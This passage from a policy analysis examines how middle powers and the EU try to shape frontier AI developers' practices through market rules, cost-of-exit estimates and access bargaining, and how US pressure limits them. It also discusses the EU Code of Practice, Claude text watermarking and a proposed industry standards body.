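| Selective alignment | Singapore | It works with different partners on different subjects and offers procedures they can all use | The Model AI Governance Framework, which industry groups adopted as a template |
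| Normative intermediation | India | It changes how other governments describe the problem | Development and inclusion as themes of the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi |

None of these examples involves a frontier developer changing a model or a safety practice. The Korean waivers concerned chip plants, and by mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke them. Tran does not claim a direct link between a country's position and its leverage, and describes the three cases as selective.

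The theory also works only if there are checkers whose results both powers accept. Singapore and South Korea got very different scores when they tested the same AI agents, and Christoph's list of members of the international network of AI safety institutes does not include China. Even Britain's institute, which is among the most experienced, needs developers' consent to access their models. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British policy.

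### Leicht's case against using these states as a lever

In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety advocates should stop trying to influence American development through other countries. He uses "middle powers" to mean roughly the richer states without a frontier lab. He counts conditions on market access as regulation of development whenever a developer cannot give up the market, because it would have to build its model differently to meet them.

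His main doubt is about enforcement. He considers the safety chapter of the EU's Code an effective tool, but expects a developer to enlist the American government as soon as a rule becomes a real burden. Since he wrote, the Commission has begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic under its new powers, which is more than he seems to have expected. But it has not yet fined a frontier developer under the Act or ordered one to change a model, so his prediction is still untested.

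On the evidence, he also underestimates how much the European rules add to California's SB 53. The EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so the EU rules probably cover many of this year's Claude models that SB 53 misses. The Code also calls for signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators in many cases, and SB 53 does not.

Leicht thinks regulation from abroad worked best when few people paid attention. Officials negotiated the GDPR quietly, and companies had built their compliance systems before anyone in Washington objected. Now presidents are involved in AI policy, and the American government watches which countries regulate American companies. Australia is a partial counterexample, because public attention moved OpenAI to respond to the Medicare breach.

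He is probably right about treaties for now. He argues that the UN has no power over an issue if a major state objects, and the United States has joined neither the September appeal nor the Paris Call. He says the advocacy groups Conjecture and ControlAI have given the only honest account of how middle powers could force the matter. Their plan includes threatening to sabotage critical digital infrastructure, and he thinks it is unworkable because each member would have a strong reason to defect.

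Finally, Leicht argues that the strategy does harm. American advocates must defend themselves against the charge of importing European rules, and advocates elsewhere lose influence because they ask their governments to use scarce leverage for the world's benefit. He does not measure the damage. The Medicare breach also weakens the claim about national interests, since Australia wants OpenAI's incident reports for its own protection.

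Most governments already follow his advice to regulate how people use AI. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, prohibitions cover what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. Such rules can work with little legal force. An expert they interviewed said Chile's consumer agency only recommended more transparency about AI, and chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves. But eight of the twenty jurisdictions, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no rule requiring reports of serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI. They could introduce one without US approval, though enforcing it against a developer abroad would be harder.

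### What developers have done

These are the clearest cases in which a frontier developer changed, delayed or withheld something under pressure from a government outside the United States and China.

| Year | What the developer did | Where it applied | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks, then let people refuse the use of their data for training | Italy and the rest of Europe | An order from Italy's data protection authority |
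| 2023 | Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU two months after most other countries | EU | Questions from the Irish data protection regulator |
| 2024 | Meta withheld its Llama models that process images | EU | Uncertainty about EU rules, mainly on personal data |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the Code of Practice | Reports go to the EU, but the tests cover a model sold everywhere | EU AI Act |
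| January 2026 | xAI stopped Grok on X from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes, and blocked such images altogether where they are illegal | Partly worldwide, partly local | Bans in Indonesia and Malaysia, investigations in Britain and California |
| 2026 | Anthropic began to watermark Claude's text | Worldwide | EU AI Act |

The launch delays in Europe came mostly from privacy law, and users elsewhere got the products on the original date. The companies lost some European customers for a while, but the delays did not reduce the risks of the same models in other countries. Such delays are almost useless to a state worried about cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the model from another country.

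#### Signing the EU's Code

The Code of Practice affects safety work more directly. A signatory with a systemic-risk model must write a safety framework, evaluate the model before release, send the AI Office a report on it, and report serious incidents. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, so companies had a commercial reason to sign.

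Frontier developers differed in how much of the EU AI Act's code of practice they accepted. Google signed while warning that the Act and the Code could slow innovation, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties, even after the Commission had clarified that signatories could opt out of specific chapters (MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025)). Meta still has to comply with the Act and must demonstrate its compliance in its own way.

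Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Code has made any model safer, because companies send their model reports to the AI Office and the public sees at most a summary. Writing a report could have led a developer to fix a dangerous flaw without the public learning of it. The lack of public examples is therefore weaker evidence of ineffective rules in the EU than in South Korea, whose ministry has not announced that its rule for large models covers any model.

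#### Claude's watermark

Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories to a code on this subject, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Marking plain text is hard because a string of characters has nowhere to store a label.

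A common way to watermark text is to influence the model's choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of likely candidates. The watermark uses a secret key to favour some candidates slightly at each step. Readers do not notice, but someone with the key can check whether the favoured words appear more often than they would by chance. A very short text contains too few choices for a reliable test, which may be why the Commission has exempted texts of 200 tokens or fewer.

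*The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, cites Anthropic as a provider that changed its product globally, by watermarking text, to comply with EU rules. The firm says that serving different models in different regions often takes a prohibitive amount of compute, which probably influenced the decision. The same constraint could lead other developers to withhold a feature from Europe. Many Anthropic users were angry because the watermark slightly changes the text itself and because they feared that lightly edited human writing would carry an AI mark.

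California's marking law, which took effect on the same day, covers images, video and sound but not text, so American law does not explain this change. The watermark is therefore the best evidence for a Brussels effect in frontier AI. But it only helps people recognise AI-written text and does not address the model's dangerous abilities.

#### Foreign and American causes

It is harder to identify why a developer changed its practices when American law requires the same thing as foreign rules. A safety framework published this year could be a response to SB 53, the EU's Code or the promises developers made in Seoul. California has an advantage because several developers are based there. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect the state's choices in implementing SB 53 to have consequences around the world.

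xAI restricted Grok under pressure from several governments. By the time it announced the new limits, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, and Britain's online safety regulator and California's attorney general had opened investigations. The EU opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act later in January (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). Indonesia and Malaysia acted first, which suggests that a block by a smaller state can matter when several other governments are moving in the same direction.

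Sam Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would slow down, in the same week as the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, but the timing alone does not show that the appeal influenced him. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for a controlled pace of development earlier that month, and OpenAI was also dealing with its own breaches and a failed safety test.

### What leaving one market would cost

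A developer will accept a foreign rule if complying costs less than leaving the market. South Korea is a useful test because its government can order a service suspended. No frontier developer publishes its Korean revenue, so the estimate below assumes that a country's sales are proportional to the size of its economy.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in 68 billion dollars a year. South Korea accounts for about 1.6 percent of world output. If Anthropic's revenue were proportional to output, it would earn 1.1 billion dollars a year there, or about 3 million a day.

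The cost of complying depends on what the law requires. If, for example, it requires risk assessments and reports, and the company hires twenty people at 500,000 dollars each to produce them, complying would cost 10 million dollars. If it instead requires an evaluation that delays each new model by three months, and a new model would raise the company's sales by 10 percent, the company would lose three months of that increase with each delay.

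| Option | Rough cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Hire staff for Korean risk assessments and reports | 10 million dollars a year |
| Launch a new model three months late in South Korea only | 27 million dollars |
| Leave South Korea | 1.1 billion dollars a year |
| Launch a new model three months late everywhere | 1.7 billion dollars |

Anthropic would readily hire the staff, since they cost less than four days of Korean sales. Rather than delay the model everywhere for South Korea's sake, it would launch on time in other countries and three months later in South Korea, as Google did with Bard in the EU. The Korean government could get its evaluation and even refuse the model if the results were bad, but the rest of the world would already be using it.

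The result depends on the assumptions. If South Korea accounted for twice as much of Anthropic's revenue, leaving would cost 2.2 billion dollars a year, more than one worldwide delay would cost but less than two would. Profit would be a better measure than revenue, and using it would lower the estimated cost of leaving, because the company would no longer pay to serve Korean customers. A developer short of computing power could also sell the freed capacity elsewhere. But the lost customers may not come back, and a rival that stays would gain them.

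The EU produces about a sixth of world output, which would make its market worth about $11 billion a year to Anthropic. The EU could require a three-month delay for each of several models a year before leaving would cost Anthropic less than complying. The EU's larger market explains much of why so many cases in the table are European.

At least one technology company has already partly withdrawn from a market of roughly this size. When Canada, whose economy is somewhat larger than South Korea's, required platforms to pay for news in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. Google stayed and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. These different responses to the same law are a reason not to treat any single estimate as a prediction.

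### Pressure from Washington

If the American government joins the dispute, a country risks its exports as well as its access to a product. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. Canada had dropped its digital services tax two months earlier, days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

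South Korea made a concession to the United States in a joint fact sheet of November 2025, agreeing that American companies should not face discrimination or unnecessary barriers from Korean digital laws, including rules on online platforms. The text does not mention the AI Basic Act, but a ministry deciding whether to suspend an American chatbot would have to consider the commitment.

Brazil faced harsher treatment. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, citing the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and court orders against American social media companies. Days later his trade representative opened an investigation that covered Brazil's rules on digital trade. Even so, Brazil's deputies have just passed their competition bill for large platforms, and domestic disputes are enough to explain the delay to the AI bill.

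World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources cannot show how much of the delay to Europe's high-risk AI rules was due to American pressure and how much to genuine problems with putting the rules into practice.

The United States can also withhold the models themselves. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) dates the order to 12 June and the models' return to 1 July.

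No foreign rule has affected a frontier developer nearly as much as the order did. The order was not a punishment for any country's AI law. It also hurt American users, so the US government would probably hesitate to repeat it in the same form. But if Anthropic learned to check users' nationality reliably, a later order could single out one country with little harm to anyone else.

Brookings expects the United States to object even to a modest joint effort by middle powers. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use its security ties as leverage or impose tariffs on semiconductors. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. The draft warns governments that membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The immediate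 target seems to be China's new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Kazakhstan, a Pax Silica member, has also joined, but the wording could cover a group of middle powers too. The letter is undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

### Rules that the developers propose for themselves

Frontier developers also want common standards, preferably American ones. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in France on 17 June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules. Altman called for an international forum for testing. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the coalition, but that the leaders made no binding commitments. Five days before the lunch, the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models.

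In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). They had originally wanted a body with federal oversight. A draft White House order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

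The planned authority would:

- support outside testing of models before release
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises
- certify independent auditors

This resembles the plan that Australia's government announced in November, except that no government would be involved. It is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can enforce its rules because federal law requires most brokers to join and a federal agency supervises it. The AI body would at first have neither mandatory membership nor federal supervision, and nobody has announced what it could do to a member that broke the rules. The first round of assessments would leave out Meta and many developers of open-weight models. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will keep competitors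 out.

A small state could use the authority's work in its own law. Australia, for example, still needs a legal definition of a frontier model, and it could adopt the authority's criteria and make its standards compulsory. But a government that did this would be enforcing rules that three American companies wrote. A company facing a stricter national rule could also argue that the industry standard is enough.

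### Bargaining for access instead

Several writers think these states should aim for a secure share in frontier AI and worry less about regulating it. They agree that depending on a few American companies is dangerous but disagree about the remedy.

In January, Leicht advised governments to prepare for AI that others build by defending themselves against misuse, protecting their economies and taking AI seriously in national strategy. Countries that became stronger this way might later regain some influence over development. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026), published in February, argued that middle powers could compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. By June, Leicht had gone further and proposed, in an interview that Tom Reed wrote up, that allied democracies build frontier models together for something like 500 billion dollars over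 four years. The alliance would spend 125 billion a year, about as much as one of the five American technology companies that Brookings expects to invest more than 700 billion between them in 2026.

In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj considers this an all-or-nothing gamble and suggests that the allies first bargain together for access, using their combined positions in the chip supply chain.

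Forethought, a research organisation that studies very advanced AI, thinks middle powers have little chance of catching up by building their own models. It assumes that American companies will develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and that other countries will need guaranteed access to it. Governments could host data centres in exchange for access, buy shares in the developers and use their models so widely that cutting a country off would be expensive. Their last resort would be a credible threat to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead, which Forethought admits is far outside what politicians would currently consider. If they could not secure access, their next step would be to insist that any superintelligence refuse to help its owners crush other countries, which would be very hard to verify.

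Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not use their place in the chip supply chain to apply pressure, because that would provoke the confrontation they need to avoid. It recommends "modular sovereignty", under which countries share the cost of large training runs, computing and testing but control their own applications. They should concentrate on AI for critical systems such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care who operates the system as well as what it costs. Governments would create the market by committing to buy from one another. Even this would probably need several hundred billion dollars. Japan's Noetra project, one of the proposed starting points, is planned to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which would remain exposed to American jurisdiction.

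Safety rules conflict with access when a government fears that a strict rule will lead a developer to withhold a model. But a government can also seek both in the same contract. A country that hosts a developer's data centre could ask for guaranteed supply, prompt incident reports and time to test new models. It would have some leverage because the developer could not easily move the data centre. Anthropic's safety agreement with Singapore is a small example, though it does not involve a data centre.
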